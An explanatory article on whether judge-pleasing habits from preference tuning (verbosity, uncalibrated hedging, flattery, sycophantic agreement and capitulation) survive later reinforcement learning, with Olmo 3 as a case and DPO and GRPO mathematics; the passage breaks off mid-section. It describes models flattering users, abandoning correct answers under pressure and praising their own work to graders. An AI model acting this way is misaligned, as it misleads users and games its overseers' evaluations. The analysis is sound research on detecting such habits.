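# Whether judge-pleasing habits from preference tuning persist into later reinforcement learning

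## Two rounds of training and the habits in question

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. It writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the model language and facts but does not make it a dependable assistant, so developers continue with post-training, often in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning (RL).

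SFT trains the model to imitate supplied answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to train it towards the kind a judge preferred. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. The judge in preference tuning is often another language model, because human labelling is slow and expensive. These AI judges can be consistently biased, for instance towards answers that are long, full of caveats or flattering, regardless of quality. A model tuned on their judgements can learn to write such answers and carry the habit into RL.

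### One model through the three stages

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines: Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The example here is the Instruct model with 7 billion parameters.

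Its SFT stage used about 2.15 million prompts, each with a supplied answer. Training raised the probability of every token in that answer. The answer's text was the only training signal, with no score or comparison with an alternative.

Preference tuning used 259,922 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks this total down into roughly 125,000 pairs from each of two methods, plus 10,000 pairs built on longer conversations. In one method, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. No judge read these pairs; the developers assumed that the larger model wrote better. In the other method, four models from a pool answered each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the best and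 worst became the pair. An AI judge therefore chose only about half of the preference pairs, so a habit that appears after preference tuning need not come from the judge.

The RL stage used 171,950 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each, a program or an AI judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish off-policy learning, which uses answers from outside the current model, from on-policy learning, which uses answers that the current model has just written. SFT and the usual form of preference tuning are off-policy, so they can teach a model to write things it would hardly ever have written on its own. RL is on-policy, so it can reinforce compliments only if the model writes some. If preference tuning has made compliments common, they will be among the answers that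 RL scores.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. Models trained without it are useful for comparison, though they usually differ from preference-tuned models in many other ways.

### The preference-tuning objective

The method in the Olmo 3 pipeline is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without running RL at all. Its standard objective is

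$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of all such triples. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the SFT model the stage starts from. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the model near the reference.

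At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0, which gives $\sigma = 0.5$. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$ and $\sigma$ rises to about 0.53. Training continues to widen the gap over all pairs at once.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out where the formula comes from. Take some reward $r(x,y)$ and look for the model that earns as much of it as possible while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference. The solution is

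$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last step is to assume that the chance of $y_c$ winning the comparison is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the DPO objective remains. A DPO-trained model thus contains an implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference did.

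The formula has no term for truth, length or tone, so the model is guided only by the labels and may learn any feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues used a variant that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, so that length alone does not produce a large ratio. This changes how the update is calculated but not which answer the judge picked.

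### Later RL, with one group of eight

Much of the work on this subject uses an RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An RL algorithm needs a baseline for judging whether an answer is good, and GRPO uses the other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes eight answers, three of which give the correct result, 408. A checking program scores those three 1 and the rest 0, so the group's average is 0.375. Each correct answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a form of GRPO that then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.48, to get advantages of about +1.29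 and −0.77. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable, within limits on how much one update may change. If all eight answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If one of the three correct answers opens with a compliment to the user, the update makes both the compliment and the multiplication more likely. The update makes the compliment less likely when it opens a wrong answer.

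Standard GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. When that reference is the preference-tuned model, the penalty discourages the loss of its habits as well as its skills. Ettinger and colleagues removed both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Two experiments described as GRPO may therefore differ in a setting directly relevant to whether a habit survives.

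### Where the later reward comes from

A verifier is a rule or program that checks an answer against a known result, and RL that relies on one is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, the Olmo 3 verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests, and for formatting instructions, it checks every constraint in the prompt. A compliment or a caveat does not raise the reward from this kind of verifier, and lowers it only if it breaks the format.

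A rubric reward uses a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the common form as a weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

with $K$ criteria $c_k$, a weight $w_k$ for each, and a score $s$ for how well answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion. In the cases that matter here an AI judge supplies $s$. Take an invented rubric for a question about a rental deposit: 3 points for the correct rule, 2 for the main exception, 1 for noting that local law may differ. An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 5 of 6 points. One stock sentence about local law brings the sixth, whether or not the model had any reason for doubt. A rubric narrows what a judge can reward, but someone has to write the criteria, and a criterion can itself pay for a habit.

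An open-ended AI judge has the most freedom. It reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score for overall quality. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, Qwen3 32B is the judge for general chat, with or without a reference answer. The published prompt, for the version with a reference answer, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and an appropriate level of detail as criteria. These criteria are reasonable, but a longer or warmer answer can look better on several of them at once.

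*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how such a score enters GRPO, again with eight answers for each prompt. Instead of using the single mark the judge printed, the experimenters averaged all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a mark of 8 a probability of 70 per cent and a mark of 9 a probability of 30 per cent, the score is 8.3. Finer scores mean fewer ties, so even a slight preference for one style can separate two otherwise equal answers. The experimenters then evaluated the trained models with a different, "gold-standard" judge. It is worth keeping the training judge, which supplies the reward, separate from the reference judge, which only measures whether quality really improved.

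Real pipelines mix these sources. According to the published counts, 49,950 of the 171,950 RL prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, or 29 per cent, are general chat, which an AI judge scores. Blank and colleagues, like many others, call the whole stage RLVR, so a result "after RLVR" in this model comes from training on both judge and verifier scores.

### Verbosity, hedging and flattery as things to count

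Verbosity is length that adds nothing the user needs. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model could write "Canberra". A verbose model might instead use 26 words: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Australia is a country in the Southern Hemisphere, and its capital is Canberra, which serves as the seat of government." The simplest way to measure verbosity is to count tokens per answer on a fixed set of prompts, comparing only answers that are equally correct. For models that reason before answering, the final answer has to be counted separately, since a hard problem may need a long calculation.

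Hedging means expressing doubt or reservation, with phrases such as "may", "it is possible that" or "you may wish to consult an expert". A tester can count the share of answers that hedge their main claim, but the raw share is a poor guide because some hedging is useful. The hedge in "The letter was probably written in 1648, but the manuscript has no date" helps the reader judge how far to trust the claim, whereas "Seven times eight is probably 56" adds needless doubt to a settled fact.

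Hedging is calibrated when it follows the real chance of error, which a tester can check by counting hedges separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model hedges on 40 per cent of the questions it gets wrong and 10 per cent of those it gets right. A hedge then means the answer is more likely to be wrong. If a later version hedges on 60 per cent of both, a hedge no longer means this, although the model sounds more careful. To show that uncalibrated hedging pleases a judge, the tester must also have that judge score the same answer with and without the hedge.

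Flattery is praise that the user's question or work has not earned, such as "What a brilliant question!" in reply to a request for a train time. It is measured as the share of answers that contain such praise, preferably on prompts where the quality of the user's work is known. Blank and colleagues distinguish this sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They measure sycophantic agreement with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study first answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways without offering evidence, and the rate is the percentage of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. Capitulation is dropping an answer under such pressure, and deference is moving towards a view the user has stated, whatever the model's own answer. A model can do either without praising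 the user, so praise and agreement need separate tests.

A model can write for approval without flattering the user. A sentence such as "This response covers every part of the question and contains no errors" is of little use to a user and is better suited to a grader. The measure for this habit is the share of answers in which the model assesses its own work or addresses an evaluator. It should be reported separately from flattery because a model could stop complimenting users during later RL and start recommending its answers to the judge.

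### When one judge enters twice

Suppose one AI judge labels the preference pairs and later scores the answers in RL. If it favours caveats, preference tuning makes them more common. RL then samples from a model that writes many caveats, and the judge can reward them again. If a verifier replaces the judge in RL, caveats no longer earn that reward, but they aren't necessarily penalized.

Olmo 3 comes close to this arrangement, but its two judges differ. GPT-4.1 labelled preference pairs, and Qwen3 32B judged chat answers in RL. However, Qwen3 32B also wrote the chosen answers in about half of the preference data, so it was later scoring a model already trained toward its own writing style. GPT-4.1 also extracted some of the reference answers that the RL judge used, and it was the judge in AlpacaEval, one of the chat benchmarks on which Ettinger and colleagues report results. Two rounds can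 therefore share a judge to some degree even when the named judges differ.

The question is then what later RL does to a habit that preference tuning installed, and how much that depends on the source of the later reward. Examining only the final model is not enough to answer this, because if a model is verbose after both rounds, the verbosity may come from the first judge, or the second judge could have produced all of it alone. The quantity to measure is carryover, which is the difference in the habit, after identical later RL, between models that had the preference tuning and matched models that did not.

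## Four possible outcomes and what the mathematics predicts

To measure carryover, a tester compares tuned models with controls, which started from the same SFT model but skipped the preference tuning. Percentages are awkward for this comparison, for reasons that a worked example will make plain, so it helps to convert them to log-odds. If a habit appears in a share $p$ of answers, its log-odds are

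$$L(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A habit at 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, one at 33 per cent about −0.7, and one at 10 per cent about −2.2. In log-odds, carryover is

$$C = L(p_{\text{tuned, after}})-L(p_{\text{control, after}})$$

The same difference before later RL is the gap that preference tuning created. Comparing the gaps before and after later RL gives four possible outcomes. In the invented cases below, compliments initially appear in 33 per cent of the tuned model's answers and 10 per cent of the control's, a gap of 1.5 in log-odds.

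| Outcome | Tuned model after later RL | Control after later RL | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 58% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Kept | 58% | 23% | 1.5 |
| Extinguished | 12% | 11% | 0.1 |
| Redirected | 5%, while self-praise rises from 2% to 30% | 4%, while self-praise rises from 2% to 12% | 0.2 for compliments |

Later RL amplifies the habit if carryover exceeds the original gap, keeps it if the two are equal, and extinguishes it if carryover is near zero. A result of 0.7 would fit none of these labels, and a tester should report it as a gap that has about halved.

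Redirection involves a second habit. In the last row, the new judge no longer rewards compliments to the user and instead rewards the model for praising its own answers. Redirection requires both that the old gap shrinks and that the tuned model takes up self-praise more than the control does. If the control took up self-praise just as readily, the new judge alone would explain the self-praise.

These names describe the effect of preference tuning on the habit, not how common the habit is. If compliments rose to 60 per cent in both groups, the model would flatter more than before, but carryover would be zero. A habit can also become rare in both groups while the gap between them stays as wide as before. "RL removed the flattery" could therefore mean that compliments became rare or that preference tuning no longer affected how often they appeared, and these claims require different evidence.

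### How a reward tilts the starting model

The formula behind DPO also describes an idealised version of later RL, with the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference. The usual penalty for moving away from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the answers that the new model writes. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

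*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Rearranging gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

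$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this form goes back to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and research on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it. On that reading, a preference-tuned model's habits enter later RL as part of the prior.

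To apply the formula to a habit, divide the possible answers into those that show it and those that don't. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's answers with the habit, and $m_0$ the average over its answers without it. Adding up the new probabilities on each side gives

$$L(p_{\text{after}})=L(p_{\text{before}})+\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The last term is the tilt. If the judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ for the habit and otherwise scores both sets of answers alike, the tilt is $b/\beta$. When a tuned model and a control receive the same tilt, their log-odds shift by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. In the ideal case, later RL should therefore preserve the carryover, however common or rare the habit becomes.

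This prediction holds only if the tilt is the same for both models and each model's penalty is measured from its own starting point. The tilt could differ because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages over each model's own answers. Preference tuning may have made compliments more effusive as well as more frequent, and a judge could score effusive compliments differently. If a developer measured both penalties from the common SFT model and trained to the optimum, the two models would end up identical and carryover would be zero.

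The same algebra covers several rounds of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers repeatedly resetting the reference to the current model and training again on the same reward. The tilts add up, so $k$ rounds at strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$. By the same reasoning, a judge that labels the preference pairs and later supplies the reward tilts the model twice. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower $\beta$ produced equivalent scores on the reward used in training, as the formula implies, but resets produced significantly higher true reward. The outcome therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

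### One habit with three later rewards

Suppose 10 per cent of answers contain a compliment after SFT, and preference tuning adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a compliment. The log-odds rise from −2.2 to −0.7, which raises the rate to 33 per cent. A slight bias in the judge is enough to produce this increase. If the judge picks the complimentary answer in 53.7 per cent of pairs that are otherwise equal, the log-odds of that choice are about 0.15. At the optimum, DPO divides these log-odds by its parameter $\beta$, so the gain is about 1.5 when $\beta=0.1$. Actual DPO runs stop before the optimum, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

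The tuned model and an untuned control go through the same later RL, under the ideal formula. Compliments don't affect the later reward in the first row, raise it in the second, and lower it in the third.

| Tilt from later RL | Tuned model | Control | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of rates | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% | 10.0% | 23.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 57.5% | 23.2% | 34.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
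| −2 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

The indifferent reward leaves the tuned model where it was. The favourable reward raises its rate to about 58 per cent, and the control's only to 23 per cent. The gap between them grows from 23 percentage points to 34, which suggests that later RL amplified the effect of preference tuning, but the ratio of the two rates falls from 3.3 to 2.5, which suggests that the effect faded. Under the penalty, the gap shrinks and the ratio rises. All of these results come from the same model of training, in which the only change is that both groups move by an equal amount in log-odds.

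The disagreement arises because percentages are limited to between 0 and 100. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the rate of a habit by about 24 points if it starts at 33 per cent, but by only 13 if it starts at 10 per cent, because rates change fastest near 50 per cent. A tester who cares how many users receive unearned praise should still report percentage points, because a rise from 33 to 58 per cent affects more people than a rise from 10 to 23. But percentage points can't show that the two rounds of training interacted.

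Log-odds can also mislead if the tester pools different kinds of prompt before converting. Suppose half the prompts ask for feedback on a poem, and the control compliments the user on 50 per cent of them. The other half ask for train times, and the rate is 1 per cent. Preference tuning raises the log-odds by 1.5 on both kinds. The pooled rates are then 25.5 per cent for the control and 43.0 per cent for the tuned model, a log-odds gap of 0.8. A later penalty that lowers the log-odds by 2 on every prompt brings the pooled rates down to 6.0 and 19.2 per cent, a gap of 1.3. The gap seems to have grown by more than half, although it stayed at 1.5 on each kind of prompt. The tester can avoid this by computing the log-odds gap separately for each kind of prompt and then averaging the gaps.

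Log-odds are also harder to measure precisely when rates are close to zero. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, the log-odds gap between 33.2 and 10.0 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.25. Between 6.3 and 1.5 per cent, the margin is nearly ±0.6, because the control produces only about 15 compliments. Once the habit is rare, it therefore takes many more samples to tell whether it was kept or partly extinguished.

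### What decides the direction of the tilt

A judge may reward a habit without any criterion that mentions it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens under the ideal formula. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(h,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

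where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model. (Their own $\beta$ stands for the strength of optimisation and is the inverse of the one here.) The habit becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the answers that the starting model already writes. Shapira and her or his co-workers apply this to deference, with $h=1$ when an answer endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

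When $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, so deference grows if answers that endorse the false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. Under stronger optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind, which can be illustrated with simple numbers. If every agreeing answer earns 1, while 5 per cent of corrections earn 3 and the rest earn 0, agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15. With $\beta=1$, the tilt is +0.33 in favour of agreement. With $\beta=0.5$, the few high-scoring corrections dominate and the tilt is −1.05. The same judge and starting model can thus produce more deference or less, depending on the strength of the penalty.

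In their analysis, the reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. It depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, which can be negative even when agreement wins more than half the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so a reward fitted to these choices slightly favours correction.

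These results assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model can represent any distribution over answers. The account of where the reward comes from also assumes unlimited comparison data. Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in practice, using factual questions with a false belief planted in the prompt. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it had the higher average score and fell on the others.

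That is good evidence for the direction of the effect, though selecting among samples is not a second round of training. The 128 answers also came from instructions to agree or to correct, while the covariance is over answers the model writes without such instructions. Testing for carryover would require scoring each starting model's own answers, since preference tuning may have changed which answers the later judge rewards.

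### Without a KL penalty

Many RL runs omit the KL penalty, as Olmo 3's did, and the ideal formula then no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum without a penalty puts all probability on the answers with the highest reward. If only one answer has the highest reward, the optimum is the same for every starting model. The starting model can still affect how training approaches that optimum, and real training may stop before reaching it.

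Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the route in a simplified setting, where a model chooses directly among a few outcomes. The log ratio of outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i-p_j a_j$, where $a$ is an outcome's reward minus the current average. With just two outcomes, a compliment that earns a bonus $b$ and no compliment, this becomes

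$$\frac{dL}{dt}=2b\,p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.22 at 33 per cent and 0.09 at 10 per cent, so under the same reward the tuned model initially moves about 2.5 times as fast as the control in log-odds. The equation predicts that when the tuned model has risen from 33 to 58 per cent, the control will have risen from 10 to only 15 per cent. The gap in log-odds will have grown from 1.5 to 2.1. This amplification does not depend on the choice of scale.

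In this simplified setting, rewarding the habit amplifies the difference between the models only temporarily. After three and a half times as many steps, the control reaches 58 per cent too. The tuned model is then at 88 per cent, and the gap has fallen from its peak to 1.7. A penalty in the same setting steadily shrinks the gap toward zero from the start. By the time the tuned model has fallen from 33 to 6 per cent, the control has fallen from 10 to 4, and the gap is 0.5.

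GRPO changes these speeds because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding equation in *Rate or Fate?* for a grader that sometimes errs. If a habit alone decides the reward, its log-odds change at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which cuts the tuned model's initial speed advantage from 2.5 times to 1.6. If other features cause most of the variation in reward, the advantage stays near 2.5. The equation also implies that the share of a consistently penalised kind of answer eventually falls as $1/t^2$ and no longer depends on its starting value, which is consistent with the shrinking gap.

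Reinforcement learning can also change habits that don't affect the reward. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to every correct answer, with or without a compliment. Rad and colleagues find that, among equally good kinds of answer, their version of GRPO converges on whichever was most common at the start. Compliments would therefore disappear if they started in 33 per cent of correct answers, but spread to all of them if they started in 60 per cent. If preference tuning put a habit in more than half of correct answers, a verifier that doesn't score the habit could still make it universal. Sinha and colleagues go further and call such a collapse unavoidable even when all rewards are equal. Their own equation doesn't fully support that, because equal rewards for every outcome make every $a$ zero, and the probabilities stop changing. The effect requires some wrong answers that score lower than the correct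 ones. Both analyses also treat each kind of answer as a separate choice, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for compliments and for arithmetic.

Including a KL penalty does not guarantee the ideal result either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that GRPO's usual way of adding an estimated penalty to the loss gives biased gradients, so training does not optimise the intended objective. If another common estimator is used in the loss instead, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so on average the run is equivalent to one with no penalty. We therefore can't tell from a report that a run "used KL" how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point.

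Even a correctly implemented KL penalty can allow a habit to become nearly universal. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy if the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. Their experiments concern problem-solving strategies, but the same arithmetic applies to habits. In the worked example, a tilt of +6 raises the control to 97.8 per cent and the tuned model to 99.5. The gap is still 1.5 in log-odds, but few tests would detect it, and most testers would record the habit as universal in both groups.

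*ARMOR* (2026) adds that the standard penalty penalizes a model for writing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but only slightly for dropping likely ones. A model can therefore collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the shortcut is already common. The penalty for moving from the starting rate $p$ to compliments in every answer is at least $\beta\log(1/p)$. Preference tuning roughly halves this minimum, from 2.3$\beta$ for the control to 1.1$\beta$ for the tuned model.

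### Short runs, correlated features and drift

The ideal formula describes a fully trained model, but many runs stop well before that point. Two models that have barely changed will show almost the same gap as before, so "kept" after a short run may mean only that little training took place. A tester can guard against this by checking that later RL changed something it was supposed to change, such as accuracy or the training judge's score. How far a habit disappears also depends on the number of steps. If its share falls as $1/t^2$, cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times as many steps. Rad and colleagues find a slower $1/t$ decline when the grader sometimes fails good answers.

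A verifier can also reward a habit indirectly if the habit is correlated with correct answers. Suppose 60 per cent of complimentary answers to a prompt are correct, against 50 per cent of plain ones. In the ideal case, the tilt from a verifier that returns 1 or 0 cannot exceed the log of the ratio between these rates, here $\log 1.2\approx0.18$. A tilt of that size would raise the share of complimentary answers from 33 to about 37 per cent. The tilt towards long answers could be much larger, because on a hard problem answers with full working may be correct several times as often as short ones. The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. If a model just compliments users more on easy questions, GRPO gives the compliments no credit, because it compares each answer only with others to the same question.

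Such correlations are a likely reason a tuned model and its control would receive different tilts. In the control, longer answers may usually contain more working. If preference tuning taught the other model to pad, many of its long answers contain the same working as its short ones, plus filler. The verifier then rewards length in the control, while length has nearly no effect on reward in the tuned model, so the length gap between the models narrows without any penalty on verbosity.

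If a habit is unrelated to reward, it changes by chance. When one or two of eight answers to a prompt contain a compliment and happen to be correct, the update reinforces the compliment along with everything else in them. These accidental effects should largely cancel over many groups, but nothing returns the habit to its original level. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result about the language in which models reason. Rewarding only the final answer places no upper bound on how far that language can drift from human language, whereas SFT does place one, because it ties the model to a fixed set of texts. The proof covers only how much drift is possible, so the actual drift of a habit in a given run has to be measured.

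Chance affects the two models unequally. If a model writes compliments in 33 per cent of its answers, only 4 per cent of its groups of eight contain none. At 10 per cent, 43 per cent of groups contain none, so RL cannot compare answers with and without compliments in those groups. A control that never writes compliments cannot learn them from RL, however highly the judge would score them. Exposure therefore combines propensity with the rate at which the judge wrongly rewards the pattern. The gap between one tuned model and one control can also widen or close by accident, so measuring how much of a change is due to chance requires repeated runs from each starting point under each later reward.

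## Checking that the preference judge installed the habit

A model can come out of preference tuning with a habit that its judge never rewarded. The models that wrote the answers may already have had the habit, or it may have accompanied another quality that the judge favoured. To call a later difference carryover from the judge, a tester therefore has to show that the judge favours the habit and that its choices made the habit more common in the tuned model. There is plenty of published evidence about what judges favour, but much less about how their choices affect the model.

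### What human and model judges favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from human choices. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, and a logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the worked example above, a lean of 3.7 points was enough to triple the rate of compliments.

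Agreeing with a user is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model label whether the user's claim was valid before comparing the answers. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. Much of this agreement was with valid claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment, so whether human feedback rewards sycophancy depends on the dataset.

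Reward models, which are networks trained on preferences to give each answer a single score, have clearer faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. The test for agreement added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the models could already judge correctly, and they then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Hedging the correct answer by starting it with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one stated with doubt.

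The results on length were mixed. Fein and colleagues compared concise correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, with padded versions averaging 477. An old reward model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised padding so heavily that a padded correct answer could score below a wrong one. General language models used as judges also differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three preferred padded answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. People seem to prefer longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, and refusal or disclaimer language with one 2.14 points lower.

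If human raters and reward models mostly penalize hedges, as the evidence suggests, preference tuning should teach a model to hedge less, contrary to a common expectation. A tester who finds more caveats after tuning should check for an unusual judge prompt, a rubric criterion that rewards caveats, or a source other than the judge.

Because judges vary this much, the tester has to examine the judge that labelled the pairs. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a usable method in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* and apply it to 18 judges and 12 kinds of bias. They take pairs that people have already ranked and edit them to add one feature, such as length, confident wording or agreement with the user. A strong model then discards any pair in which the edit changed which answer is better. They count bias only where the judge ranked the original pair correctly, since a judge that can't tell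 which answer is better will make mistakes with or without the added feature.

A biased judge can install a habit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against an AI judge and varied only the judge's rubric. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. One of the social harmony criteria was to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics emphasising the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and grew throughout training. It appeared for all 20 values, which is strong evidence that the rubrics caused it, but it was small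 even though the values were chosen to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Capitulation after preference tuning in Olmo 3

In that experiment, the judge alone determined the reward. In ordinary preference tuning, a judge only chooses between answers that other models have written. Blank and colleagues examined how this tuning affects capitulation in Olmo 3 7B.

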